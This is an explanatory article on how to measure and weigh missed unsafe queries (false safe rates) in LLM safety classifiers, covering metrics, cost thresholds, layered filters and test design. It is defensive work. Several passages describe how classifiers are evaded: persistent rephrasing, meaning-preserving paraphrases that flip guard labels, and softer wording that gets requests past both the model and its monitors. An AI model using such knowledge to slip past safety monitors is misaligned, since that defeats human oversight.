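# False safe rates in LLM safety classifiers: the cost of missed unsafe queries and how to measure them

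## What a safety classifier decides and the two ways it can be wrong

A safety classifier is a model that reads text from a conversation with an AI system and labels it safe or unsafe. Companies that offer large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these classifiers to block requests for help with things like weapons, fraud and self-harm. A written harm policy defines what counts as unsafe, and policies differ between developers.

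A classifier can label an unsafe query safe, which lets the query through, or label a safe query unsafe, which may leave someone with an ordinary question without an answer. The false safe rate (FSR) is the share of unsafe queries that the classifier labels safe. The false unsafe rate (FUR) is the share of safe queries that it labels unsafe. The two errors are rarely equally harmful, so an operator has to judge how many false alarms one missed unsafe query is worth (the miss-cost ratio, λ). The operator needs both rates to make that judgement, but published results often report them under other names or combine them into a single score.

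### Where the classifier sits

Many deployments screen the main model's input, its output, or both. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, calls these checks "input guards" and "output guards". An input guard reads the user's prompt before the main model does, so blocking a prompt there also saves the cost of running the main model. An output guard reads the response before the user sees it and can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request. However, the system may have to hold back text until the check finishes, which delays the response.

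A flag does not always lead to a refusal. The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with separate classifier models in front of it. If they detect a request related to cybersecurity, or to biology and chemistry, a less capable model answers instead and the user gets a notice. A false alarm then gives the user a lower-quality answer, which is a smaller loss than no answer.

Other classifiers check conversations after they happen. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes one that scores logged conversations against 14 categories of harm so that human reviewers know where to look. Here, a miss leaves a harmful conversation undetected, and a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time.

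Researchers have also begun to test classifiers on the reasoning that some models write before they answer. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that this reasoning can spell out a harmful method even when the model refuses to give it in the final answer. Of the 18 classifiers they tested, 14 did best on prompts and worst on reasoning, so a classifier's result on one type of text is a poor guide to its result on another.

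The FSR measures the classifier, not the whole system around it. A miss by an input guard may not lead to harm, because the main model may still refuse. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tested six LLMs on prompts in Bangla, first as classifiers and then as assistants. As classifiers, the models labelled 47.0% of the unsafe prompts in Bangla script as safe. As assistants, they gave real help in between 5% and 22% of their responses to harmful prompts. The gap is wide, although the figures are not strictly comparable because the first also counts prompts that are merely offensive.

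### Three kinds of model do the job

The simplest option is to give a general-purpose LLM a harm policy and ask it for a verdict. The operator can change the policy just by editing the prompt. The drawback is the amount of computation, since the model has to process the policy and usually writes out some reasoning before its verdict. The three general-purpose LLMs that Ovalle and colleagues tested used about 5 to 14 times as much computation per item as their own classifier.

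A general guard model is trained specifically to classify content for safety across broad categories of harm. Meta's Llama Guard is the best-known family. Google's ShieldGemma covers sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. Both came with their own lists of harms, whereas some newer guard models, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, apply whatever policy the operator writes into the prompt. These newer models closely resemble a prompted general-purpose LLM, except that they have been trained specifically for safety classification.

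Domain guard models learn the vocabulary and harms of particular fields. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents one for finance, medicine and law, built starting from 2,646 technical terms. The paper's motivating example is a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset evaluations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction that a lender or regulator applies to an asset's value to allow for risk, so the request seeks help with misrepresenting what assets are worth. A general classifier that does not connect the word with finance could miss the request, but the example does not show how often general models miss specialist harms.

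Some classifiers return only a label, safe or unsafe. Others return a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which an item counts as unsafe. In both cases, either label can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

### The four outcomes

Suppose a classifier screens 10,000 queries, of which 100 are unsafe. It catches 60 of those and misses 40. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 safe queries.

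| | Label: unsafe | Label: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe queries** | 60 caught (true positives) | 40 missed (false negatives) | 100 |
| **Safe queries** | 198 false alarms (false positives) | 9,702 correctly passed (true negatives) | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 258 flagged | 9,742 passed | 10,000 |

All the usual measures come from these cells.

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
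| False safe rate (FSR) | missed ÷ all unsafe | 40 ÷ 100 = 40% |
| False unsafe rate (FUR) | false alarms ÷ all safe | 198 ÷ 9,900 = 2% |
| Recall | caught ÷ all unsafe (1 − FSR) | 60 ÷ 100 = 60% |
| Precision | caught ÷ all flagged | 60 ÷ 258 = 23% |
| False omission rate | missed ÷ all passed | 40 ÷ 9,742 = 0.4% |
| Accuracy | correct labels ÷ all queries | 9,762 ÷ 10,000 = 97.6% |
| Prevalence | all unsafe ÷ all queries | 100 ÷ 10,000 = 1% |

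The FSR and the FUR are each calculated from one row of the first table, so neither would change if unsafe queries became ten times as common but were otherwise of the same kind. Precision and the false omission rate are each calculated from one column, which mixes safe and unsafe queries, so they change with prevalence. Precision is only 23%, even though the classifier flags just 2% of safe queries, because safe queries are so much more common that this 2% outnumbers the 60% of unsafe queries it flags.

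Accuracy has a similar weakness, because when unsafe queries are rare, it mostly measures how a classifier handles safe ones. A classifier that passes every query gets all 9,900 safe ones right and scores 99%, higher than the 97.6% above, even though its FSR is 100%.

A check on labels in *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) shows the same effect with real data. The researchers had Llama Guard and a judge based on DeepSeek label the same 400 responses, and treated Llama Guard's labels as correct. The DeepSeek judge agreed with Llama Guard on 90.25% of the responses and had a FUR of only 3.85%. But it labelled safe 26 of the 62 responses that Llama Guard had labelled unsafe, an FSR of 41.94%. Llama Guard can also be wrong, so a "miss" here is a disagreement between two fallible models. If the DeepSeek judge were the reference instead, Llama Guard would have missed 13 of the 49 responses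 that the judge labelled unsafe.

### The false omission rate

The false omission rate is easy to confuse with the FSR because both have the number of missed unsafe queries as the numerator. The FSR divides that number by all unsafe queries, while the false omission rate divides it by all queries the classifier passed. In the example, the FSR is 40% and the false omission rate is 0.4%.

The false omission rate, the share of passed queries that are unsafe, can make this classifier look better than it is. The rate is only 0.4%, but it would be just 1% with no classifier, because 1% of the traffic is unsafe. It is low mostly because most of the passed queries are harmless. When unsafe queries are rare and false alarms are few, the false omission rate is roughly the prevalence multiplied by the FSR (here 1% × 40%). On traffic where one query in a thousand is unsafe, the same classifier's false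 omission rate falls to about 0.04%, though it still misses 40% of the unsafe queries.

An operator can multiply this measure by the volume of passed traffic to find how much harmful material remains in it. Converting the measure to an FSR also requires the number of unsafe queries the classifier caught.

### One rate, many names

A false negative is an item in the positive class that a classifier puts in the other class. The term means a missed unsafe query only if unsafe is the positive class. Ovalle and colleagues state this convention, and Wu and colleagues use it in their formulas, but either class can be the positive one. If safe were the positive class, the 40 misses in the example would be false positives, and the false negative rate would be 2% instead of 40%.

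The choice of positive class varies. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026) studies models that decide whether a web agent (an AI system that operates websites for a user) should execute an action, ask the user first or block it. To measure how well the models separate "ask" from "block", the paper treats "ask" as the positive class.

Even when unsafe is the positive class, terms vary between sources. HiveTrace, which runs a leaderboard of guard models, uses the statistical terms, while *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses "missed-attack rate" and "benign pass rate". Abbreviations are more confusing because the same one can have opposite meanings. In *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), ASR stands for attack success rate, the share of unsafe prompts that get an unsafe or non-refusing answer. In *ConceptGuard* (2025), it stands for attack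 safety rate, the share of unsafe prompts that the model's own safeguards block. An ASR of 90% is therefore very bad in the first paper and good in the second. Both rates describe how the main model responds, so neither is the FSR of a separate classifier.

| Name in the literature | Equivalent | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, false negative rate (FNR) | FSR | HiveTrace; Wu and colleagues |
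| Missed-attack rate | FSR | *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* |
| Unsafe-as-safe rate (USR) | FSR | Kabir and colleagues |
| False-safe execution rate | FSR, for an agent's actions | Hu and colleagues |
| Unsafe recall, true positive rate | 1 − FSR | *BanglaVeilGuard*; *ConceptGuard* |
| False positive rate (FPR), false alarm rate | FUR | HiveTrace; Wu and colleagues |
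| Specificity, benign pass rate | 1 − FUR | *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* |

Companies sometimes publish a flag rate, which counts both correct catches and false alarms. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure puts a rough ceiling on the share of all sessions with false alarms, but it doesn't measure misses.

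### Why F1 and accuracy hide the direction of error

The most common headline score for safety classifiers is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Written in terms of the four outcomes, it is

F1 = 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + missed + false alarms).

F1 adds misses and false alarms together, so a classifier can trade one for the other and keep its score. The classifier in the example has an F1 of 33.5%. A second classifier that misses only 2 of the 100 unsafe queries but flags 387 safe ones has the same F1, although its FSR is 2% instead of 40%. Accuracy also adds the two errors together, and it ranks the second classifier below the first, at 96.1% against 97.6%, which is the wrong order for anyone worried about misses.

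In tests by Ovalle and colleagues, two guard models had similar F1 scores but very different error rates. On 3,195 requests, 1,479 of them harmful, Qwen3Guard in strict mode scored an F1 of 78.4% and GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B scored 76.5%. Qwen3Guard flagged 29.3% of the safe requests, while GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B flagged 4.8%. Qwen3Guard missed fewer harmful requests, with an FSR of about 14% compared with about 35% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, calculated from the published counts. Unusable answers counted as errors. Qwen3Guard has the higher F1, but GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B has the higher accuracy, at about 81% compared with 78% when calculated from the same counts.

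Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. Its strict mode treats "controversial" as unsafe, while its loose mode treats it as safe. In loose mode, the same calculation gives an FSR of about 50%, so one model misses either a seventh or half of the harmful requests, depending on how the operator treats the middle label.

Wu and colleagues' results give reason to doubt their claim that F1 reliably indicates whether safety judgements are correct. On prompts, Llama Guard 2 and the larger version of Llama Guard 3 had similar F1 scores (70% and 73%), but Llama Guard 2 had a much higher FUR than FSR, while the larger Llama Guard 3 had a higher FSR than FUR.

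F1 also depends on prevalence, because precision does. If half of all queries were unsafe, the classifier with an FSR of 40% and a FUR of 2% would have an F1 of 74% instead of 33.5%, even though it would treat each query the same way. Prevalence varies this widely between test sets. About 57% of the prompts in *TRACE* are unsafe, compared with roughly 7% in ToxicChat, which Artificial Analysis used and which contains real prompts from a public chatbot. At low prevalence, a few errors can change precision, and therefore F1, considerably. In one set of 945 responses in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), only 6.5% were harmful, and fifteen extra false alarms plus one extra miss cut precision from 0.689 to 0.568.

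*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* distinguishes harm-F1, which treats unsafe as the positive class, from macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the unsafe and safe classes. The classifier in the example has a harm-F1 of 33.5%, a safe-class F1 of 98.8% and a macro-F1 of about 66%.

A single accuracy figure also combines the two kinds of error. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, the guard model gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 46.3% on a measure of accuracy across several policies, and the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%. The guard model made fewer errors by that measure, but these figures don't show whether it missed fewer unsafe cases or raised fewer false alarms.

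Reporting the FSR alone would not fix the problem, because a classifier that flags everything has an FSR of zero. Hu and colleagues found a model that came close to this. It wrongly let a web agent proceed in only 0.08% of unsafe cases and blocked 99.9% of the actions that called for blocking, but it did not recognise any of the cases where asking the user would have been enough.

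## When a missed unsafe query costs more than a false alarm

The two classifiers have the same F1 of 33.5%, but one has an FSR of 40% and the other an FSR of 2%. Switching to the one with the lower FSR prevents 38 misses and adds 189 false alarms, or about five for each miss prevented. The switch is worthwhile if a miss does more harm than about five false alarms, which means a miss-cost ratio (λ) above about 5.

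λ is a judgement about harm, so no test can measure it. Many researchers assume it is high. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, write that missing harmful content "poses greater risk" than a false alarm, and they rank 14 guard models by recall without calculating costs. Qwen Guard ranks first with 84% recall, but their published counts imply that it also flagged about 46% of the safe samples. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm and how rare unsafe queries are.

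### Why a miss may cost more

A missed unsafe query is worse than a false alarm when the harm it could enable is severe and irreversible. A student whose harmless question about a virus triggers a filter can rephrase it or look elsewhere, but nobody can undo an attack with a biological weapon. Anthropic expected its biology filters on Claude Fable 5 to raise many false alarms in the near term, and accepted them because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic".

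Anthropic's classifier blocks some harmless and low-risk requests so that fewer harmful ones get past. The company calls this band of blocked requests a "safety margin", and made it wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

Misses are also harder to notice than false alarms. A person who runs into a false alarm knows about it and may complain. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in their own product. Claude Code found one with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Someone who gets harmful help has no reason to report it. Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. A filter that blocked every exchange would probably have drawn complaints on the first day. An operator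 who adjusts a classifier mainly in response to complaints will therefore tend to lower the FUR and may not notice the FSR rising.

This difference depends on users being able to see the filter. If it is hidden, users may not recognise a false alarm, so false alarms can go unreported too. Anthropic, for example, at first hid one of Fable 5's safeguards, which limited help with developing frontier language models. After criticism, it told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible.

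Finally, people can exploit a miss repeatedly once they find it. Hu's *Safety-Flag*, a July 2026 comparison of 13 models acting as safety classifiers, acknowledges that such measurements could help an adversary find a classifier that under-flags a particular harm. Even without a published weakness, an attacker can keep rephrasing a query. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting through, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 65% of the time, so an FSR measured on single attempts understates the risk from a persistent attacker.

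### The cost of false alarms

The main counterargument is that safe queries vastly outnumber unsafe ones, so even a small FUR affects many people. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) argues that flagging 10% of harmless queries would make a service worse for millions of users, and that real deployments often need a FUR below 1%.

With the FUR limited to 1%, a fine-tuned classifier caught 40.0% of unsafe items when it answered directly and 13.8% when it reasoned first, for FSRs of 60% and 86%. If those test results carried over to a service with a million queries a day, 1,000 of them unsafe, the direct version would catch 400 unsafe queries and raise 9,990 false alarms, or about 25 false alarms per catch.

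Some of the people blocked by false alarms need help with something important. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that Llama Guard blocked 64 harmless clinical queries, a FUR of 6.4%. Security work has a similar problem, because finding a flaw to fix it looks much like finding one to exploit it. When Anthropic strengthened Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier, it said the new version would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Users can apply for an exemption, but techtipsy objected to having to wait several business days and provide identity documents.

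Science questions can also trigger the filters. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests in which Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56% when the safeguards intervened.

The cost of a miss also depends on how much harm it adds. techtipsy argues that criminals can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. If a freely available model would give the same help, blocking the request prevents little harm, and λ should be lower. This argument is weaker for a model with abilities that no freely available model has. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model, so a miss there could give an attacker help they couldn't get elsewhere.

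### When to flag a single query

Once an operator has chosen λ, it can work out when to flag a query. Let p be the probability that the query is unsafe, and count the cost of a false alarm as 1 and the cost of a miss as λ. Flagging is a mistake only if the query is safe, so its expected cost is 1 − p. Passing is a mistake only if the query is unsafe, so its expected cost is λp. Flagging is cheaper when

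λp > 1 − p, or equivalently p > 1 ÷ (1 + λ).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for flagging a query is a 50% chance that it is unsafe. The threshold falls to about 9% if a miss is 10 times as bad (λ = 10) and about 1% if it is 100 times as bad (λ = 100). At λ = 100, an operator should therefore flag a query that is 98% likely to be harmless.

The rule applies the principle in Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) of using the classifier's probability estimates to choose the label with the lowest expected cost. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the threshold as the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the two error costs, which is 1 ÷ (1 + λ) here. The costs can also vary by item. An operator could set λ to 1,000 for biological weapons and flag anything with a probability above 0.1%, while using a threshold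 of 50% for mild insults.

The rule only works if the probabilities are accurate, meaning that about 9% of queries with a score of 9% are unsafe. *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that it is not enough for scores to rank items from less to more likely. Hu found that all six general-purpose LLMs in the main comparison were overconfident.

A probability that is accurate on a test set can be wrong on traffic with a different share of unsafe queries. Suppose a classifier's scores are accurate on a test set that is half unsafe. Unsafe queries then get a score of 90% nine times as often as safe ones. If 1% of real queries are unsafe, safe queries are 99 times as common as unsafe ones, so 9 out of every 108 queries with this score are unsafe, or about 8%. That is below the 9% threshold for λ = 10, so the operator should let these queries through despite their 90% score.

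An operator without reliable probabilities can instead try many thresholds on labelled queries and keep the one with the lowest total cost. The labelled set must have the same proportion of unsafe queries as real traffic, or the operator must reweight it to match.

### The expected cost of a classifier

To choose between classifiers, an operator needs the average cost over all queries. Hu uses the formula

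R = (1 − π) × FUR + π × λ × FSR,

where π is prevalence. The first term is the share of all queries that are false alarms. The second is the share that are misses, multiplied by λ. R is therefore the average cost per query, measured in false alarms.

Two models from Safety-Flag show how much prevalence matters. OLMo-2-7B had a FUR of 9.8% and an FSR of 54.1%, while Qwen2.5-32B had a FUR of 18.6% and an FSR of 8.7%. If 1% of queries are unsafe and λ is 10, OLMo has the lower expected cost, at 0.151 per query against 0.193 for Qwen, even though it misses more than half of the unsafe items.

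The two models cost the same when

λ = (1 − π) ÷ π × (difference in FUR) ÷ (difference in FSR).

FUR differs by 8.8 percentage points and FSR by 45.4. At 1% prevalence, there are 99 safe queries for every unsafe one, so OLMo has the lower expected loss until λ reaches about 19. At 0.1% prevalence, that threshold rises to about 194.

Hu maps the cheapest model at five levels of prevalence and three values of λ:

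| Prevalence | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-7B |
| 5% | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| 10% | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| 25% | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| 50% | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Gemma-2-9B |

The map leaves out the option of having no filter, which has an FUR of zero and an FSR of 100%, so its cost is πλ. At 1% prevalence and λ = 10, that cost is 0.10, less than OLMo's 0.151. Having no filter also has a lower cost than OLMo in the other four cells where the map shows OLMo as best. At 1% prevalence, OLMo's cost falls below that of no filter only when λ passes about 21, and by then Qwen's cost is lower than both. At every other prevalence, Qwen also has the lowest cost of the three by the time OLMo improves on no filter, so OLMo is never the best of these options. Flagging everything would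 cost 0.50 in the only cell where the map shows Gemma as best, slightly less than Gemma's 0.511.

Adding a better classifier can change which option is best. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, which Hu tested as a reference model but left off the map, had a FUR of 5.7% and an FSR of 24.9%, both lower than OLMo's. If the options are no filter, OLMo, Qwen and gpt-4.1-mini, and prevalence is 1%, using no filter is best until λ reaches about 7.5. From there, gpt-4.1-mini is best until λ reaches about 79, and Qwen is best above that.

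The formula also shows what a limit on false alarms implies about λ. At its default threshold, the reasoning version of the classifier in *Reasoning's Razor* caught 76.9% of unsafe items at a FUR of 15.3%. The direct version caught 40.0% at a FUR of 1%. By this formula, the reasoning version is the better choice once λ passes about 38 at 1% prevalence, or about 390 at 0.1% prevalence. An operator who chooses the direct version to keep the FUR at 1% is in effect assuming that λ is below the value for their prevalence.

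These figures apply to real traffic only if the classifiers' error rates there match their test results, which they may not. The rates for OLMo and Qwen are averages over seven sets of about 200 items each, including one built from harmless prompts that look dangerous. On ToxiChat, which contains offensive and inoffensive dialogue, the break-even λ at 1% prevalence drops from 19 to about 7. On Aegis, which covers a wide range of harms, OLMo makes more errors of both kinds than Qwen, so Qwen is the better choice at every λ. An operator should therefore calculate the break-even λ from error rates on queries like those it receives.

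### What a second filter adds

Operators often use several safeguards together, so the effect of one safeguard's miss depends on whether another catches the query. Suppose one filter has an FSR of 40%, another has an FSR of 10%, and the system blocks a query if either filter flags it. If their errors are independent, both filters miss 40% × 10% = 4% of unsafe queries, and those get through. If the second filter misses only queries that the first also misses, 10% get through, the same as with the second filter alone.

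Filters tend to miss the same queries because some queries are hard for all of them. Suppose half of all unsafe queries are worded indirectly, and two filters miss 80% and 20% of these but catch all the bluntly worded ones. Even if the filters' errors on the indirect queries are independent, 16% of those queries get past both filters, which is 8% of all unsafe queries. Multiplying the filters' overall miss rates, 40% and 10%, would give only 4%.

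*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested 21 pairs of filters on 344 harmful requests that the main model refused in blunt wording but answered in softer wording. At a combined FUR of at most 1%, 15 of the 21 pairs missed more requests together than they would have if their misses were independent. The excess was usually modest. The best pair missed 163 requests, against a predicted 149. Because the test included only requests that softer wording had helped past the main model, it left out many of the blunt requests that most filters catch. The overlap could be larger across a wider mix of requests.

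A second filter also adds false alarms. If two filters each flag a different 1% of safe queries, together they flag 2%. In Karne's tests, pairs of filters with a FUR of 1% each had a combined FUR of 1.5% to 1.9%. The best pair missed 108 requests at a combined FUR of 1.8%, while the best single filter missed 153 at 1%. When Karne loosened that single filter to a FUR of 1.8%, it missed 116, so most of the pair's improvement came from accepting more false alarms.

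The main model's own refusals are another layer of protection, but Karne found that every filter caught a smaller share of the unsafe requests the model answered than of those it refused. Multiplying the overall FSR by the share of unsafe queries the model answers would therefore underestimate how many get past both layers. It is better to measure the FSR on the unsafe requests the model would answer, and set λ according to the harm those answers could do. Access controls and later monitoring, which Anthropic uses alongside its classifiers, can further reduce the harm from a miss if they catch cases the other layers don't.

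### Separate weights for agents

An AI agent can act as well as answer, so a missed unsafe query may lead to an unauthorised payment or a leaked password. Unlike a simple filter, an agent can also stop and ask the user. In *Beyond Plausible Prediction*, Hu and colleagues put separate weights on the errors that web agents make when they execute, ask or block. The agent should ask when the user's intent or authority is unclear and the user could clarify it, and block when the policy forbids the action outright.

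The Expected Security Loss combines the errors into a single score. Executing an unsafe action adds 10 points to the loss, and stopping a safe one adds 2. Failing to identify the evidence that makes an action unsafe adds 3 points, whatever the model then decides. Without the evidence penalty, one false safe decision counts as much as five false unsafe ones, so λ is 5. Under the threshold rule, an agent should stop when the probability of harm is above about 17%.

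The penalty for missed evidence can affect the loss more than the decisions do. WebSynthesis-Qwen3-8B, which never correctly chose to ask, had a loss of 1.77 per case. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recognised about three-quarters of both the "ask" cases and the "block" cases, but had a higher loss of 2.12. Both models almost always executed safe actions and rarely executed unsafe ones, so nearly all of their loss came from missed evidence. False safe decisions add more to the loss when they are common. In a smaller test of 300 cases, GPT-5.6 executed 11.25% of the unsafe actions, which added 0.9 to a total loss of 3.04.

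In the main test, 80% of the actions were unsafe, so false safe decisions affected the result far more than they would on ordinary traffic. If only 1% of actions were unsafe and the weights stayed the same, stopping 1% of the safe actions would count about as much as executing 20% of the unsafe ones.

The loss also treats asking and blocking as equivalent. An agent that blocks every action it should ask about incurs no penalty, although the user may have been able to approve the action in seconds. A separate weight for asking would fix this. Suppose that executing an unsafe action adds a loss of 5, blocking a safe one adds 1 and asking always adds 0.2. If the user's answer reliably shows whether the action is safe, the policy with the lowest expected loss is to execute when the probability of harm is below 4%, ask between 4% and 80%, and block above 80%. These numbers are illustrative, and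 asking does not protect against a user who intends the harm.

### When the asymmetry holds

A high λ justifies a strict filter only if the filter catches enough unsafe queries relative to the false alarms it causes. If a stricter setting adds 50 false alarms for every extra unsafe query it catches, it is justified only when λ is above 50. When unsafe queries are rarer, each extra catch comes with more false alarms, so λ has to be higher.

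The case for accepting more false alarms to prevent misses is strongest for harms that could kill many people. If one query in a million sought serious help with a biological weapon, moving from OLMo's error rates to Qwen's would add about 194,000 false alarms for every miss prevented. An operator could reasonably accept that if the prevented miss might have led to a pandemic, but would want good evidence that the main model could provide such help. When prevalence is this low and the potential harm this large, the result depends almost entirely on rough guesses about both.

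When a query is flagged, Fable 5's switch to a weaker model hurts users less than a refusal would. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, the pass rate was 17.6% for tasks the safeguards diverted to the weaker model and 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 answered itself. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap is only a rough guide, but the weaker model still completed some of the diverted tasks. λ would be lower if the system refused outright.

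A missed unsafe query is only slightly worse than a false alarm, and can be less harmful, when the possible harm is minor or the information is easy to find elsewhere. Letting through a mildly offensive joke may do less harm than refusing a nurse's question about a dangerous dose. The same service can receive both of these queries and requests about biological weapons, so a single λ for all its traffic will be too high for some harms and too low for others.

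## How to measure a false safe rate

An operator that sets a different λ for each kind of harm also needs a separate FSR for each, measured on queries like those it receives. To measure each FSR, the operator writes the harm policy, collects unsafe queries and similar safe ones, has people who know the field label them, freezes the classifier's settings, and then reports both error rates. The policy has to come first because a tester who has already seen the classifier's mistakes can redefine "unsafe" so that they no longer count as mistakes.

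### Write the harm policy

An FSR means little without the policy that defines which queries are unsafe, and policies can differ even on ordinary cases. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a safety classifier made of LLM agents that debate each case, used a policy based on one from the industry consortium MLCommons. Under this policy, a response that gives medical, legal or financial advice without a clear disclaimer is unsafe. If a classifier labels a correct answer about a medicine as safe when the answer has no disclaimer, that is a miss under this policy but not under one that prohibits only dangerous advice.

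A usable policy also covers borderline cases, such as fiction and general knowledge. The policy in *CourtGuard* allows general information anyone could find with a search engine, but not detailed instructions that go beyond it.

### Collect unsafe queries and matched safe ones

The unsafe queries should come from sources that don't depend on the classifier under test, such as domain experts, misuse reports or a random sample of logs. If they all come from queries the classifier has already flagged, it will flag nearly all of them again and its false safe rate will look close to zero.

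A test set should include several wordings of each request. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested six guard models on paraphrases that kept a text's meaning. Among texts that the models had confidently rated unsafe, the label flip rate was 36% to 75%, depending on the model. A test with only one blunt wording of each request could therefore make a classifier look much more reliable than it is.

The safe queries should share the topic and vocabulary of the unsafe ones. "How do lenders set the haircut on a bond?" is a good match for "How can I hide the haircut on these bonds from an auditor?" Poorly matched safe queries make the FUR look too low. In the Bangla test set from Kabir and colleagues, 576 of the 698 safe prompts were customer complaints adapted from product reviews. The six LLMs wrongly flagged only 0.8% of the safe prompts, but that is weak evidence of how often they would flag an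 innocent question about drugs or crime.

Matched pairs also can't measure the FUR if both items are harmful, because the FUR is measured on safe items. For example, *Shieldstral* (2026) built test items by contrasting neighbouring harm categories, which tests whether a classifier can tell those categories apart.

### Label the queries

The labellers should know the field the queries come from, because someone who doesn't know what "haircut" means in finance can make the same mistake as a general classifier. At least two people should label each query independently, without seeing the classifier's output.

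The tester should report how often the labellers agreed, along with a measure that allows for chance, such as kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

The rate of unanimous agreement and kappa can differ considerably. In *CourtGuard*, three people labelled responses to nine types of prompt. They agreed unanimously on 92% of responses to one type of attack, but their kappa was only 0.53. For another type, they agreed unanimously on 80% of responses and had a kappa of 0.73. This is probably because nearly all responses to the first attack got the same label, so the labellers would often have agreed by chance.

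Some disagreements reflect real ambiguity, which a yes-or-no label hides. *Bielik Guard* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, collected seven or eight ratings per text from more than 1,500 volunteers. For scoring, a text counted as hateful only if at least 60% of its raters said so, so a text at 55% did not. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, has a separate "disputed" label, much like Qwen3Guard's "controversial". With such a label, a tester can report the FSR on clearly unsafe items separately from the results on disputed ones.

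Researchers often reduce the cost of labelling by having models label the items first. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) accepted a label whenever three LLMs agreed, which they did on 20,133 items, and sent the other 12,327 to people. If all three models missed the same harm, it would enter the test set as safe, and a classifier that also missed it would be scored as correct. *Who Judges the Judges?* also started with labels from three models, but experts then checked a random 20% of the cases on which the models agreed.

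### Fix the prompt, the threshold and the handling of unusable outputs

Once testing starts, the model version, prompt and threshold should stay the same. *Bielik Guard* shows how much a threshold can matter. Its smaller model produced too many false alarms about crime, so the developers recalibrated the threshold. On 3,000 real user prompts, the FUR fell from 1.20% to 0.63%. But on 520 toxic prompts, nearly all about crime, the share of harm labels that the model detected fell from 70% to 56%. Reporting only one of these results would make the change look like a clear improvement or a clear mistake.

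LLMs sometimes answer without a usable label, so the tester also needs a rule for these cases. Suppose a model gets 100 unsafe queries, flags 70, passes 10 and gives unusable answers to the other 20. Leaving out the unusable answers gives an FSR of 10 ÷ 80 = 12.5%. Counting them as safe gives 30%, and counting them as unsafe gives 10%. The right choice depends on what the real system does when the check fails. If it lets the query through, an unusable answer to an unsafe query is a miss.

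*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026), which tested LLMs on classifying security threats, left invalid answers out of its scores. Smaller models gave more of them, so this choice probably made those models look better than they would be in use. Kabir and colleagues counted unusable answers as errors, although they had only four.

*CourtGuard* handled invalid answers differently for different models. It gave one model up to 20 extra attempts to produce a valid answer, and counted some malformed answers from another as safe. For a judge based on Llama-3-70B, it reports 1,560 valid answers out of 1,785, but the four outcome counts add up to 1,785, so they must include the 225 invalid answers. The reported false safe rate is 71%, but if all 225 were counted as misses, the rate on valid answers alone would be about 60%.

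### Report both rates with intervals

For each category of harm, a report should give the number of unsafe queries, the number missed and the FSR. Beside these, it should give the number of matched safe queries, the number wrongly flagged as unsafe and the FUR. Each rate also needs an interval, because a different sample of queries would give a different result.

The simplest textbook interval is unreliable when errors are rare. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2017), in *How to Learn a Model Checker*, use the Wilson interval instead. If p is the measured rate, n is the number of unsafe queries and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

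[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n).

Their paper also shows why readers should check the denominator. Its "false negative rate" divides the misses by all test items, including safe ones, so it is lower than the FSR.

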